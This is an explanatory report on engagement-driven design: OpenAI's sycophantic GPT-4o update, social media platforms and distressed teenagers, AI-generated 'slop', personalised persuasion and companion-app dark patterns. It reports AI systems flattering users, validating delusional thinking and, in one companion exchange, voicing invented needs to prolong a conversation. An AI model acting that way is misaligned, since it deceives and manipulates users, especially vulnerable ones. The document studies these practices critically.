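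OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of rewards for criteria such as correctness, safety and whether users like the reply. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. In its post-mortem, OpenAI said that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought the chatbot's memory of past conversations might also have contributed. The company called this an early assessment and did not publish an experiment that isolated the effect of the thumbs data.

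OpenAI's testing failed to stop the update partly because it relied on the same kind of user approval that had shaped the model. The company did not require models to pass a sycophancy test before release. Its other automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company sided with the users.

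Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Four of them said that people in the A/B test preferred the new version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had objected that HH was too eager to keep conversations going. After the release, OpenAI's teams concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked when training the model.

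A Wall Street Journal report of December 2025, reprinted in Mint as *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, describes a shift towards user signals in the training of GPT-4o that went beyond one update. One person who worked on the model told the Journal that the increase in daily users was "like a 'wow' bump". According to further passages quoted by the blogger ziyunli, ChatGPT showed users pairs of replies millions of times a day and learned from their choices. Early versions trained heavily on these choices improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning. This suggests that people were returning more for the chatbot's manner than for better answers, although a pleasant manner can have value in itself.

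An A/B test can also select a trait that nobody planned, as with the notification that brought lonely users back. OpenAI's engineers made many versions of GPT-4o and tested a handful on users, so they could have selected such a trait even without training on user reactions.

GPT-4o flattered users so indiscriminately that confident ones noticed and mocked it within days, and there is no public evidence that it reserved its flattery for vulnerable people. A version that flattered only those who responded well, like the therapy model of Williams and colleagues, might have done as well in the A/B test and provoked fewer complaints. GPT-4o's flattery may still have affected some users more than others. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, some of which led to lawsuits. We can't tell from this count how often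 such crises happen or how many would have occurred anyway.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B tests look good, and to take its expert testers more seriously. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. But Han and colleagues warn that very long-term signals, such as retention, are much harder to predict from a chatbot's replies. Daily return rates had also favoured HH, so a longer-term measure helps only if it captures something other than whether people come back.

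Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI rolled back only as far as a late-March version, which was also sycophantic, because an older one would have lost gains in maths, science and coding. In August 2025 the company released GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. That month its chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that OpenAI would try to let people use ChatGPT as they wished, but not to the point where those in fragile mental states "get exploited accidentally", according to Fortune (2025).

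The safer model, GPT-5, soon came under commercial pressure. Some users found it cold, and in October the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told employees that it was not connecting with people. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. A spokesperson told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI pays attention to whether users return because this shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. In a later memo quoted by Mint, Altman asked for "better use of user signals" after concluding that the company had dealt with the worst effects of that approach.

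Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI also lets users choose a style such as "friendly" and adjust how warm and enthusiastic the chatbot is, and that it took account of people who missed GPT-4o's warmth when it developed GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. A user who turns up the warmth at least knows it, unlike someone whose chatbot learned from other users' ratings that people like them respond to flattery. The setting offers less protection to users who choose the warmest option because they are lonely.

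## What is known about social media platforms and users' low moments?

Social media companies faced accusations of profiting from distress long before most people had used a chatbot. Leaks, lawsuits and outside experiments have since produced a good deal of evidence, much of it about teenagers. It includes a presentation Facebook made for a bank and a former executive's recollections.

### Did Facebook tell advertisers when teenagers felt low?

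In 2017, the newspaper The Australian obtained a 23-page Facebook presentation about young users. According to the newspaper's account, quoted in Ponsford's *Duopoly*, Facebook could monitor posts, pictures and interactions in real time to work out when young people felt "stressed", "anxious", "useless" or a "failure". Facebook had shown the presentation to one of Australia's four biggest banks, according to Business Insider, and it covered users as young as 14. SiliconANGLE's *Report reveals Facebook document that could help advertisers target insecure kids* (2017) says that the presentation also described "moments when young people need a confidence boost" and that Facebook confirmed the document was real.

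Facebook replied in *Comments on Research and Ad Targeting*, calling the article's premise misleading and saying it had no tools for targeting people by emotional state. It said an Australian researcher had done the analysis to help marketers understand how people express themselves, the data were anonymous and aggregated, and nobody had used the work to target advertisements. It admitted that the research had bypassed its usual review process.

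Some of the published extracts describe groups rather than individuals. Business Insider quotes a line saying that Monday to Thursday "is about building confidence" and the weekend is for "broadcasting achievements". A bank could use that to advertise on Monday evenings without knowing how any particular teenager felt. Real-time monitoring would allow much more personal targeting, but outsiders can't check whether Facebook was offering it. The Australian reported on the presentation without publishing it, as Fox News' *Facebook denies targeting young insecure users to push advertising* notes, and consumer groups had to ask Facebook to release the full text. The document is good evidence that Facebook studied teenagers' low moods and presented the results to an advertiser, but it does not establish that any teenager saw an advertisement because they felt worthless.

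Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook, made that stronger claim to a US Senate subcommittee in April 2025. *Meta allegedly targeted ads at teens based on their emotional state* (Bellens, 2025) reports her testimony that the company could identify when 13- to 17-year-olds felt worthless or helpless and shared this with advertisers. She gave the example of a girl who deletes a selfie, which an advertiser might see as a good moment to sell her a beauty product. Meta, Facebook's parent company, said her testimony was "divorced from reality and riddled with false claims" and pointed to its 2017 statement.

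Wynn-Williams was senior enough to hear executives discuss the business, and she recalled one of them boasting about how valuable teenagers were to advertisers. But she had just published a critical memoir, and the published accounts of her testimony include no advertising order or log that would confirm the selfie example. In an internal chat displayed at the hearing, a colleague confirmed that Facebook had researched the emotional state of young mothers, but this is again only evidence of research. Her testimony and the leaked presentation may also describe the same work, so they can't be counted as two independent confirmations.

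### The study Meta stopped

In a project code-named Mercury, Meta worked with the survey firm Nielsen to measure what happened when people stopped using Facebook and Instagram. *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* (2025), a Reuters report published by The Express Tribune, describes the study based on court filings by American school districts that are suing Meta. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison.

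The school districts allege that Meta shut down the project because of these results and then told Congress it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls. According to Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025), one researcher insisted internally that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison. Another employee worried that if Meta stayed silent, it would look like the tobacco companies that hid what they knew about cigarettes.

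Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the company stopped the study because it was flawed. According to LegalReader, he described it as a pilot meant to overcome "expectation effects", in which people feel better because they expect to. He said it failed because it found only an improvement among people who already thought Facebook harmed them.

The objection is fair, because people who quit Facebook know they have quit. But those who believed that Facebook was bad for them may have been right. If they improved and other participants did not, the cause could be their expectations or a real difference in how Facebook affected them, and the study's results can't show which. The filings quote selected internal messages, so they don't establish Meta's motive either.

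Changing people's feeds without telling them keeps their expectations from affecting the results, and Facebook had already run an experiment this way. In *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (2014), Adam Kramer, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock described a week-long experiment on 689,003 users. When Facebook hid some of the positive posts in people's feeds, the proportion of positive words in their own posts fell by about 0.1 percentage points. The effect was tiny, and word counts are a crude measure of mood. The experiment caused an outcry because Facebook had not asked the users for specific consent, which may help explain why companies publish so few like it.

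### What the companies knew about people who could not stop

Facebook's researchers also surveyed 20,000 American users in 2018. They classed 55% as having mild social media addiction and 3.1% as having a severe form, according to *Meta’s Unsealed Internal Documents Prove Years of Deliberate Harm and Inaction* (2025), a summary of the filings by the campaign group The Tech Oversight Project. Justin Cheng, Moira Burke and Elena Davis appear to have published the same survey in *Understanding Perceptions of Problematic Facebook Use* (2019), which includes the 3.1% figure. People in that group were more likely than other users to be going through a major life event such as a break-up. They also spent more time on Facebook, particularly at night, and rated it as more valuable to them. A break-up may make people more susceptible to the app's design, or it may give them more reason to look for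 company there.

Bridgette Norring, a campaigner whose son died after buying a counterfeit pill from a dealer he found through Snapchat, submitted a collection of unsealed company documents to the Senate in May 2026 (Norring, 2026, *Testimony*). In one, TikTok staff considered letting "vulnerable users" reset their feed or turn off personalisation, but worried about advertising revenue. In another, YouTube staff noted that limiting autoplay at night could help young people sleep. Meta employees complained in 2023 that the company kept building safety tools while still optimising teenagers' feeds for engagement. Norring chose these extracts to make a case, and a remark by one employee isn't company policy, but the documents show that staff at several companies had identified the conflict between engagement and users' interests.

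In August 2026, a former Meta data scientist told a jury in Oakland that Meta had rejected a proposal to turn on Instagram's break reminder by default because of the effect on its core metrics (Stanciuc, 2026, *Two teens in a thousand used it. Meta kept it opt-in*). Almost nobody switches the reminder on when it is optional, so it reduces engagement very little.

### The Los Angeles verdict

In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury returned the first verdict in the thousands of lawsuits that individuals and school districts have brought against social media companies over harm to young users. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman identified as Kaley or K.G.M., said that she had become addicted as a child and that this had worsened her mental health problems. Her lawyers focused on design features such as autoplay and infinite scroll, in which a feed never ends. The jury found that negligence by Meta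 and by YouTube, which Google owns, was a substantial factor in harming her, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). It awarded $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million as punishment. TikTok and Snap, the maker of Snapchat, had settled before the trial. A day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury had found, in a case brought by state prosecutors, that Meta's platforms harm children's mental health.

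Meta responded that teenage mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app". The jury did not have to find that Instagram was the only or even the main cause.

In June, Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Meta and YouTube filed notices of appeal in July, and both appeals are pending. YouTube argued at trial that it is not social media, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

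Kaley's case was a bellwether, a test case meant to guide the settlement of hundreds of similar ones, but no second jury in the Los Angeles series has reached a verdict. Kitson (2026) reports in *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta* that in the next case, three companies settled and the plaintiff dropped the claims against Meta before the August trial. All four companies then settled the case due to start in November. Settling limits a company's costs and keeps its executives off the witness stand, so the settlements are weak evidence of who would have won.

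Meta also settled with a large group of state attorneys general in August, for a total of about $18 billion according to Meta (2026). Teenagers will get a default limit of two hours a day, which they can lift only with a parent's permission. Autoplay, one of the features at issue in Kaley's case, will stay on unless a teenager or parent turns it off. EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) notes that the deal does not directly affect the lawsuits by individuals and school districts.

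### Why the plaintiffs blamed the design

Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act of 1996 generally prevents people from suing an online service as the publisher of what its users post. If a girl develops an eating disorder after watching other users' dieting videos, a claim that Instagram should have removed the videos will probably fail.

The design-defect theory avoids this by treating the app like a badly designed car. The company has a duty to make its product reasonably safe, and features that encourage compulsive use breach that duty, whatever the videos contain. The company could meet its duty by making the next video wait for a tap, without removing any videos. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a federal appeals court accepted a similar argument about a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed. The court allowed parents to sue over a fatal high-speed crash because their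 claim did not depend on anyone's posts.

The distinction between design and publishing is less clear for a feed, because the harm from infinite scroll depends partly on what people are scrolling through. In 2023, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the federal judge overseeing a parallel group of cases, ruled that Section 230 blocked claims over the feed's lack of an end, since adding one would mean publishing less of what users post. She allowed claims over other features, such as weak parental controls. Recommendation algorithms are even harder to classify, because choosing which post to show next resembles an editor's work. The appeals in Kaley's case may clarify the distinction, which also matters to families who have brought product claims against chatbot companies.

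### What engagement ranking puts in front of people

Researchers can test what a ranking algorithm does without access to a company's documents. Smitha Milli and colleagues audited Twitter's algorithm in February 2023 for *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025). About 800 American users installed a browser extension that collected the top tweets from their personalised feed and the newest tweets from accounts they followed. They then rated the tweets in shuffled order, reporting the emotions in each one, how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see more like it.

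The algorithm favoured anger and hostility, particularly in political tweets:

| Share of political tweets that | Engagement-ranked feed | Chronological feed |
|---|---|---|
| expressed anger | 62% | 52% |
| attacked the other political side | 46% | 38% |

Participants said that the algorithm's political tweets made them feel worse about their political opponents, and they did not prefer those tweets to those in the chronological feed. They slightly preferred the algorithm's selection overall, so engagement was some guide to what people wanted. The model of the divided user predicts this kind of gap between engagement and preference for political tweets, since people can react to something they would rather not see.

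The researchers also re-ranked the collected tweets by what each participant said they wanted. This reduced anger and hostility, but it may have reinforced echo chambers, because people tended to choose tweets from their own side. The researchers audited one platform at one time and did not look separately at people who were lonely or distressed. Their results show that optimising for engagement can select emotional material that users don't ask for.

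### What a small average effect can hide

Many researchers doubt that social media does much harm to the typical user. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents in *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use* (2019). Technology use was negatively associated with wellbeing but explained at most 0.4% of the variation in it. Regularly eating potatoes had a nearly as negative association. Jean Twenge, Jonathan Haidt and colleagues replied in 2022 that the analysis had combined social media with other screen use and girls with boys. They found a considerably stronger link between social media use and lower wellbeing among girls. Surveys like these cannot show how much of any link arises because unhappy teenagers go online more.

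Experiments deal with that problem better, and they also find small effects. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025), Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and a team that included Meta researchers paid users to stay off one of the two apps for six weeks before the 2020 US election. Compared with people who stayed off for only one week, those who left Facebook improved by 0.06 standard deviations on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety, and those who left Instagram improved by 0.04. A gain of 0.06 would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. Stone's objection about expectations applies here too, so the true effect could be even smaller. It could also be larger than a six-week study can show, especially for someone who started using the apps at ten.

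A platform's average effect on wellbeing can be close to zero even when some users are badly affected. Suppose an app lowers the wellbeing of 10 users in 100 by 0.5 standard deviations and raises that of the other 90 by 0.05. The average change is a loss of 0.005 standard deviations, which would be hard to detect even in a very large experiment. Ine Beyens and colleagues found a similar pattern in *The effect of social media on well-being differs from adolescent to adolescent* (2020). They had 63 Dutch teenagers answer questions on their phones several times a day for a week. After browsing social media, 46% tended to feel better, 44% felt no different and 10% felt worse. Some of that variation is probably due to chance, because each teenager gave only about 34 answers.

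A small average effect is therefore consistent with the jury's finding about Kaley, but it doesn't prove that a minority of users is harmed. In the deactivation experiment, women under 25 seemed to account for Instagram's effect, although the researchers described that analysis as exploratory. Larger samples with detailed records of use would help, and platforms hold most of those records. Under its settlement with the states, Meta will share data from consenting users with an independent research foundation, though those users may not be the ones having the hardest time.

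## How does AI-generated content use emotion to win attention?

The Twitter algorithm that Milli and colleagues audited favoured angry tweets, but people still had to write them. Image and video generators remove most of the work of making emotional posts. One person can make hundreds in an afternoon, publish them all and let the ranking system promote the few that people react to. Critics call this cheap, mass-produced AI content "AI slop".

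In *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality*, an investigation by the research group AI Forensics, Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues (2025) compare the method to opening a lock by trying every combination. If one post in 500 goes viral and earns $100, while the rest earn nothing, the average post earns 20 cents. Paying an illustrator $20 a picture would lose money at that rate, but a person whose images cost 2 cents each would make 18 cents a post on average. They would have a 63% chance of at least one hit in 500 posts and a 95% chance in 1,500, without needing to know in advance which picture will succeed or why.

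### From prompt to payout

*Where Facebook's AI Slop Comes From* (Koebler, 2024) describes a YouTube lesson in which Gyan Abhishek teaches viewers, in Hindi, to make money from AI-generated images on Facebook. He scrolls through a page called Anita Kumari, which has 112,000 followers and posts almost nothing but AI-generated images of emaciated people, starving children and natural disasters. He stops at a picture of insects eating a skeletal old man.

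To make a picture that gets likes on Facebook, Abhishek suggests starting with the prompt "poor people thin body". According to Futurism's *AI Slop Free for All*, makers type such prompts into Microsoft's AI Image Creator and upload the results to a page. Abhishek says that one picture of this kind got 700 likes within two to four hours and must have earned its owner $100 from Facebook's Performance bonus.

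That is probably too high. At Abhishek's own rate of $100 per 1,000 likes, 700 likes would earn $70. Another YouTuber quoted by Futurism puts the rate at $3 to $10, at which 700 likes would earn $2 to $7. People who teach money-making schemes also have a reason to exaggerate. But even $2 would cover the cost of many failed pictures. Advertisers pay more to reach American viewers, and Abhishek points to another page that gets most of its traffic from the United States.

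Meta has since folded the Performance bonus into a broader scheme, Facebook Content Monetization, as Fortune (2025) reported it would. Facebook now shows creators their earnings per 1,000 qualifying views, according to The Keyword. Facebook paid creators nearly $3 billion in 2025, up 35% in a year, according to Meta's *Creator Fast Track* (2026). That total covers all creators, and the share that went to AI-generated posts is unknown. Docot (2026), in *Truth, a casualty in Meta’s content monetization program*, points out that a false post has often earned its maker money before anyone corrects it.

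### Which feelings do these posts call on?

DiResta and Goldstein (2024), in *How spammers and scammers leverage AI-generated images on Facebook for audience growth*, documented an early wave of this material by studying 125 Facebook pages that had each posted at least 50 AI-generated images. In April 2024, the pages had a median of 81,000 followers and a mean of 146,681. One image posted in 2023 was among Facebook's 20 most viewed posts that quarter, with 40 million views and 1.9 million reactions.

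It showed a kitchen. Houses and cabins were the most common theme, on 43 pages, followed by children (28), wood carvings (19) and Jesus (13). Much of this early slop therefore appealed to a harmless liking for attractive rooms. The researchers found many of the pages by searching for captions that several pages had copied, so the sample does not show how common each theme was across Facebook.

The copied captions were more manipulative. Pictures of old people, amputees and infants were often captioned "No one ever blessed me" to evoke pity. Others showed someone beside a carving or a drawing with a version of "Made it with my own hands", which appeals to the ordinary wish to encourage people. Commenters congratulated an AI-generated child on a painting that was also part of the generated image.

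Religious images invite a small act of devotion. A picture of Jesus as a crab got 209,000 reactions, though some commenters were clearly making fun of it. Gizmodo's *Facebook's Twisted Incentives Created Its AI Slop Era* describes patriotic images of police officers carrying enormous Bibles and homeless veterans holding badly worded signs. *Facebook Is Letting Accounts Commit Stolen Valor Using AI Slop of Troops* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the American war against Iran has led to thousands of reels of imaginary troops. These appeal to viewers' gratitude and national pride.

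Other posts rely on horror. Stanusch and colleagues mention accounts that show murdered children narrating their own deaths, which combines grief with the curiosity that draws people to true crime. Christian (2026), in *Meta Is Allowing Horrifying AI-Generated Videos of Adults Beating Children*, found huge numbers of these beating videos on Facebook. Viewers who comment in disgust or demand that someone help the child still add to the engagement. Animal videos can attract attention without any cruelty. Michigan Public's *'AI slop' videos may be annoying, but they're racking up views* (2025) features a creator whose AI-generated kitten goes on adventures.

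Provoking outrage with AI-generated content can also be profitable. *Content Creator's AI-Generated Facebook Posts Rake In $10K-Plus A Month* (Michelle, 2026) describes a Mississippi creator who says he earns more than $10,000 a month from fictional Facebook posts that he makes with AI to provoke people. *AI “news” channels are flooding YouTube with blue-state doom* (Stan, 2026) reports that such channels attract large audiences with invented stories about the collapse of Democratic-run states. The obvious audience for these stories is people who already dislike those states' politics.

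The appeal to loneliness is the most relevant to companion chatbots. Tangermann (2026), in *Boomers on Facebook Are Leaving Comments*, describes AI-generated young women who complain that nobody notices them. One, presented as a gymnast, asks viewers to spare her a second and leave a heart in the comments. More than 100 men replied, and one offered to hold her. Another predicts that older men will scroll past, and her video drew almost 1,000 comments. Tangermann infers from their profiles and remarks that these men are old and lonely, but some of the accounts may be fake.

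Scammers can use the comments on such a post to find people who believe the picture is real. DiResta and Goldstein saw scammers' accounts reply to these commenters, ask for personal information and offer them products that did not exist.

### Who does the targeting?

The makers in these examples choose a feeling to evoke and sometimes a broad audience. Abhishek tells his students that Indians are "very emotional", and whoever wrote the line about older men scrolling past had a group in mind. But when makers post a picture on a public page, they do not usually know which individuals will see it.

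Facebook's ranking system chooses who sees AI-generated images. Between 2021 and 2023, the share of Facebook feed views that went to recommended posts from unconnected sources rose from 8% to 24%, according to Meta figures cited by DiResta and Goldstein. After the two researchers clicked on AI images for their study, Facebook showed them more, from pages they did not follow. In the same way, a widow who lingers over a picture of an old man at a graveside could be shown more pictures like it, even though the people who made them have never heard of her.

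Makers then use views and payments to decide what to produce next. DiResta and Goldstein noticed that pages would post dozens of snow carvings, then dozens of watermelon carvings. Another page switched from links to photographs, perhaps because its owner thought the algorithm preferred them. So a system like this can end up specialising in grief without anyone deciding to exploit the bereaved. Apart from the scams, there is little direct evidence on whether it leaves them worse off.

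### Do messages tailored to the reader work better?

A language model could write a different appeal for each person. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024), Sandra Matz and colleagues had ChatGPT write messages to suit readers' personalities, politics or moral values. Across four studies with 1,788 participants, the matched messages were more persuasive than the unmatched ones, though the studies relied largely on readers' own ratings of persuasiveness.

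Larger experiments that measured changes of opinion have found less benefit from personalisation. Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts (2024) gave GPT-4 the demographics and political views of 8,587 people and had it write to them about political issues. The messages shifted opinions, but tailored ones were no more persuasive than generic ones. In a 2025 study of almost 77,000 people talking to chatbots, Hackenburg and another team found that personalisation added less than one percentage point to the persuasive effect. Francesco Salvi and colleagues found a stronger result the same year in short debates. GPT-4 with personal information about its opponent was more persuasive than a human debater in 64% of the debates where the two were not equally persuasive, and without that information it did about as well as a human.

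In experiments on real platforms, it is hard to separate the effect of the message from the effect of the ranking system. In 2017, Matz and colleagues reported that Facebook advertisements matched to users' personalities got up to 40% more clicks. Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson objected that Facebook's software had selected users who were likely to respond to each advertisement, rather than showing it to people at random, so differences in who saw the advertisements could explain some or all of the increase.

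All of these studies matched messages to lasting traits, backgrounds or opinions. None of them tested messages sent to people in a passing low mood, which would better show whether AI can exploit that mood. They also measured persuasion or clicks, but a post can hold someone's attention for a long time without changing their mind.

### How much AI material do feeds carry?

In June 2025, Stanusch and colleagues checked the top 30 search results for 13 hashtags in Spain, Germany and Poland. About a quarter of the TikTok results contained AI-generated imagery, most of it photorealistic. Accounts that specialise in automated production had posted more than 80% of this AI-generated imagery. On Instagram, they found only 13 posts with AI-generated imagery.

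Kapwing's *The TikTok AI Slop Report* gives a much higher figure for May 2026. Kapwing, which sells video-editing software, opened a new TikTok account and classed 294 of the first 500 videos, or 59%, as slop. The same exercise on YouTube Shorts gave 21%. One account per platform is a very small sample, and the feed changes once TikTok tailors it to what a user likes. Kapwing also checked 10,742 videos under popular tags. Slop made up 1.3% of the fashion videos but 57% of the children's videos, and small children are the viewers least able to tell that something is wrong with a video.

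Adults aren't very good at telling AI-generated videos from real ones either. In *Sure Enough to Share?*, Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026) showed 973 American adults 18 short, silent videos of everyday scenes, half of them AI-generated. Participants identified 62.5% correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They knew they were taking a test, so people scrolling for fun may well do worse.

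On average, participants predicted their own scores almost exactly, but they wrongly thought they were better than most other people. Those who were overconfident in individual judgements were more likely to call videos human-made and to say they would share them. Overconfidence was also higher among older people and, less predictably, among those who rated their own AI literacy highly. These findings are correlations, and the study recorded what participants said they would share, not what they actually shared.

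### Does AI-generated content earn more engagement?

In the largest comparison, *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity*, Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026) used a detector to score the text of 995,629 LinkedIn posts from 0 (no sign of AI) to 1, and compared posts by the same author. Each 0.1 increase in score was associated with 1.5% more reactions and comments. If that held across the full scale, a fully AI-written post would get about 16% more engagement than one with no AI.

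AI-assisted posts on LinkedIn got more engagement, but emotion does not seem to be the reason. Positive posts did better, but AI-assisted posts were slightly less positive. Their greater length statistically accounted for 60% of the association between AI assistance and engagement, and their lack of web links for another 34%. Explicit requests to comment, share or follow accounted for most of the rest. Careful authors may also use AI for the posts that matter most, in which case engagement due to their own effort would be wrongly attributed to AI.

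LinkedIn authors who used more AI over time also posted 10.7% more often, and their engagement per post rose by 5.6%. For someone paid by the view, the extra posts may matter more than any advantage each one has. However, pictures of crying orphans are unusual on LinkedIn, so these results may not apply to pictures on Facebook.

### Feeds made entirely of AI video

In September 2025, OpenAI and Meta each launched a feed in which every video was AI-generated. OpenAI built its app, Sora, to win the attention, and possibly the advertising money, that short videos bring to TikTok, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026). iAfrica reports that Sora's downloads peaked at about 3.3 million that November. In March 2026, OpenAI announced that it would close Sora. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* gives the closing dates as 26 April for the app and website and 24 September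 for developers' access.

Sora was using a lot of computing power that OpenAI wanted for other products, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). People can post slop almost for free partly because another company pays to generate it, but a company that runs both the generator and the feed has to pay that cost itself.

Soon after Meta launched its Vibes feed, Dorn (2025), in *Doomscrolling on Vibes, Meta's new AI slop feed*, wondered whether the TikTok formula could work when almost everyone involved was a bot. It is less clear what has become of Vibes since. Sora's failure suggests that novelty alone does not keep an audience, but ordinary feeds can carry just as much AI video without promoting it as AI.

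### Have labels and payment rules helped?

AI labels could weaken emotional posts in particular. *AI labels reduce social media engagement* (Sørensen) describes two experiments by Freya Seeger, Michael Wessel and Christiane Lehrer, in which almost 700 people saw posts labelled as human-made, AI-enhanced or AI-generated. The AI-generated label lowered emotional engagement by about 46 percentage points for emotional posts and 27 for informative ones. Wessel attributes this to people expecting a real person behind an emotional post.

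The effect on a real platform seems far smaller. *Made with AI* (Carney, Riveros and Tully, 2024) compared TikTok posts from before and after the company made disclosure mandatory. Labelled posts got 7% to 8% fewer likes, according to Sherlock Communications' *How Are Audiences Reacting To AI Content Labels?*, which adds that some other studies found no change in engagement. People scrolling a feed may never notice a label that participants in an experiment would read. Wessel, citing Meta's own figures, says only about 0.006% of users engaged with the company's AI labels.

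Many posts have no label. In October 2024, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024) found no labels on the deceptive AI images it had collected from Facebook. Coverage has since improved. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) audited Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube and found that all four now apply labels automatically. But when the researchers searched for sensitive subjects such as elections and public health, only 14 of the 43 deepfakes they identified had a platform label. They also uploaded AI-generated files that still carried the standard hidden markers of their origin, and the platforms labelled only 61% of them. Partial labelling may backfire, because some studies cited in the paper found that people put more trust in misleading AI content that has no label.

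Cutting off payment would address the maker's motive more directly. According to *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (2026), YouTube updated its rules in July 2025 to better identify "mass-produced and repetitious content", and its chief executive later named managing slop as a priority for 2026. McClure (2026), in *YouTube explains its AI slop policy*, explains that AI-generated videos can still earn money if they follow the rules. Facebook's Creator Fast Track, which guarantees established creators up to $3,000 a month for three months, also accepts AI-generated content, according to The Keyword. Hutchinson (2026), in *Can the apps stop AI slop?*, notes that the platforms encourage people to use AI while trying to limit the results.

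The channels posting invented news were still drawing large audiences on YouTube a year after the rule change, so the policy has gaps, but it could have discouraged many other channels. To find out, researchers would need YouTube's records of which channels lost their payments and whether their owners stopped posting or opened new ones.

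## How do companion apps build attachment and turn it into use and payment?

Unlike the AI-generated women who ask Facebook users for a heart, a companion app's character can hold a conversation, and the company keeps earning only while people want to talk to it. Replika has had more than 30.7 million downloads but has only about 542,000 monthly active users, according to figures quoted in *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026). Some people will have downloaded it more than once, but the gap suggests that most users soon stop talking to it, which makes each attached user valuable.

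### An audit of five apps

Rauh and colleagues listed more than 130 companion apps and chose the five largest that focus on simulated relationships and offer customisable characters. In November 2025, a researcher followed the same script in each app on a factory-reset phone. The researcher created an account and a character, tried the free features, then bought in-app currency and a subscription to try the rest. The script included breaks of 4 and 25 hours to see what messages the apps sent. Two researchers independently marked up the recordings of each app after sign-up and then compared notes.

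The team made 575 observations, including 171 of human-like design and 276 of dark patterns. Of the dark patterns, 87 hid or distorted information and 100 skewed the user's choices. The table leaves out the other 89, which fitted neither description.

| App | Distorted information | Skewed choices | Human-like design | Stereotypes and erotica |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replika | 26 | 24 | 51 | 2 |
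| Nomi | 15 | 22 | 25 | 4 |
| Paradot | 18 | 13 | 58 | 13 |
| HiWaifu | 14 | 21 | 19 | 3 |
| Linky | 14 | 20 | 18 | 33 |

These counts don't rank the apps by harm. A large "subscribe" button beside a tiny "X" counts the same as a paywall in front of the character's memories, and an app with more screens gives researchers more to mark. An audit like this shows what a new user encounters, but not why the company designed it that way or whether anyone ends up worse off.

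Interviews can show how the features feel to users. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) reports interviews with 16 people who had begun a romantic relationship with a chatbot between the ages of 18 and 25, most of whom shared parts of their chat logs. The researchers recruited on social media and approached people who had posted about their relationships, so the accounts can't show how common an experience is. Ten of the relationships were continuing, and these users' accounts suggest that chatbots still use memory, unprompted messages and explicit images. The audit's details about specific apps, such as prices and reward schemes, may have changed since November 2025.

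### What each feature offers the user and the company

Companion apps are always available, so they can comfort users when friends are busy or asleep. A Replika user told her companion she was afraid of dying alone with her cats. It replied that she would meet plenty of people, "and you have me". She told Chen and Hiniker that this made it seem less like a tool and more like a person. Constant availability also benefits the company by making use habitual. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) cites interviews with 14 Replika users, some of whom talked to the app at lunch or before bed, or kept it open while they worked.

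Memory makes people feel known. One woman's companion would bring up small details she had mentioned days earlier, which she took as a sign that he cared. Memory also makes switching apps harder, because a character in a rival app wouldn't know the user. Paradot tells users that it is creating memories, then offers them a paid upgrade when they tap to read them. Companions may remember less than they appear to. *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026), an audit of what companions claim about themselves, found that one system discarded most of its observations about users, with the largest share discarded for those who talked to it most.

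Simulated self-disclosure makes users feel trusted. Replika's characters keep a "diary" of what they supposedly did and thought while the user was away, and some entries seem designed to start a conversation or draw out personal details. Other characters express needs. A student who used ChatGPT as a companion mentioned that he was tired of studying and asked how ChatGPT was. A short answer would have been enough, but it said it had begun to wonder whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. He immediately asked what was worrying it, which gave the company a longer conversation.

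Users can customise their partner's appearance to suit their tastes, and Replika users can also decorate the room where their character lives. People tend to value things more when they helped make them, which Michael Norton, Daniel Mochon and Dan Ariely called the IKEA effect in 2012. The same may be true of characters. The apps sell items for characters in virtual currencies, which obscure the real price and leave users with small balances to come back and spend. Paradot charged more for white skin tones than for others. Realistic movement can also make it harder to leave. One man decided to give up Kindroid, another companion app, but went back because its characters could wave and move their mouths as they spoke.

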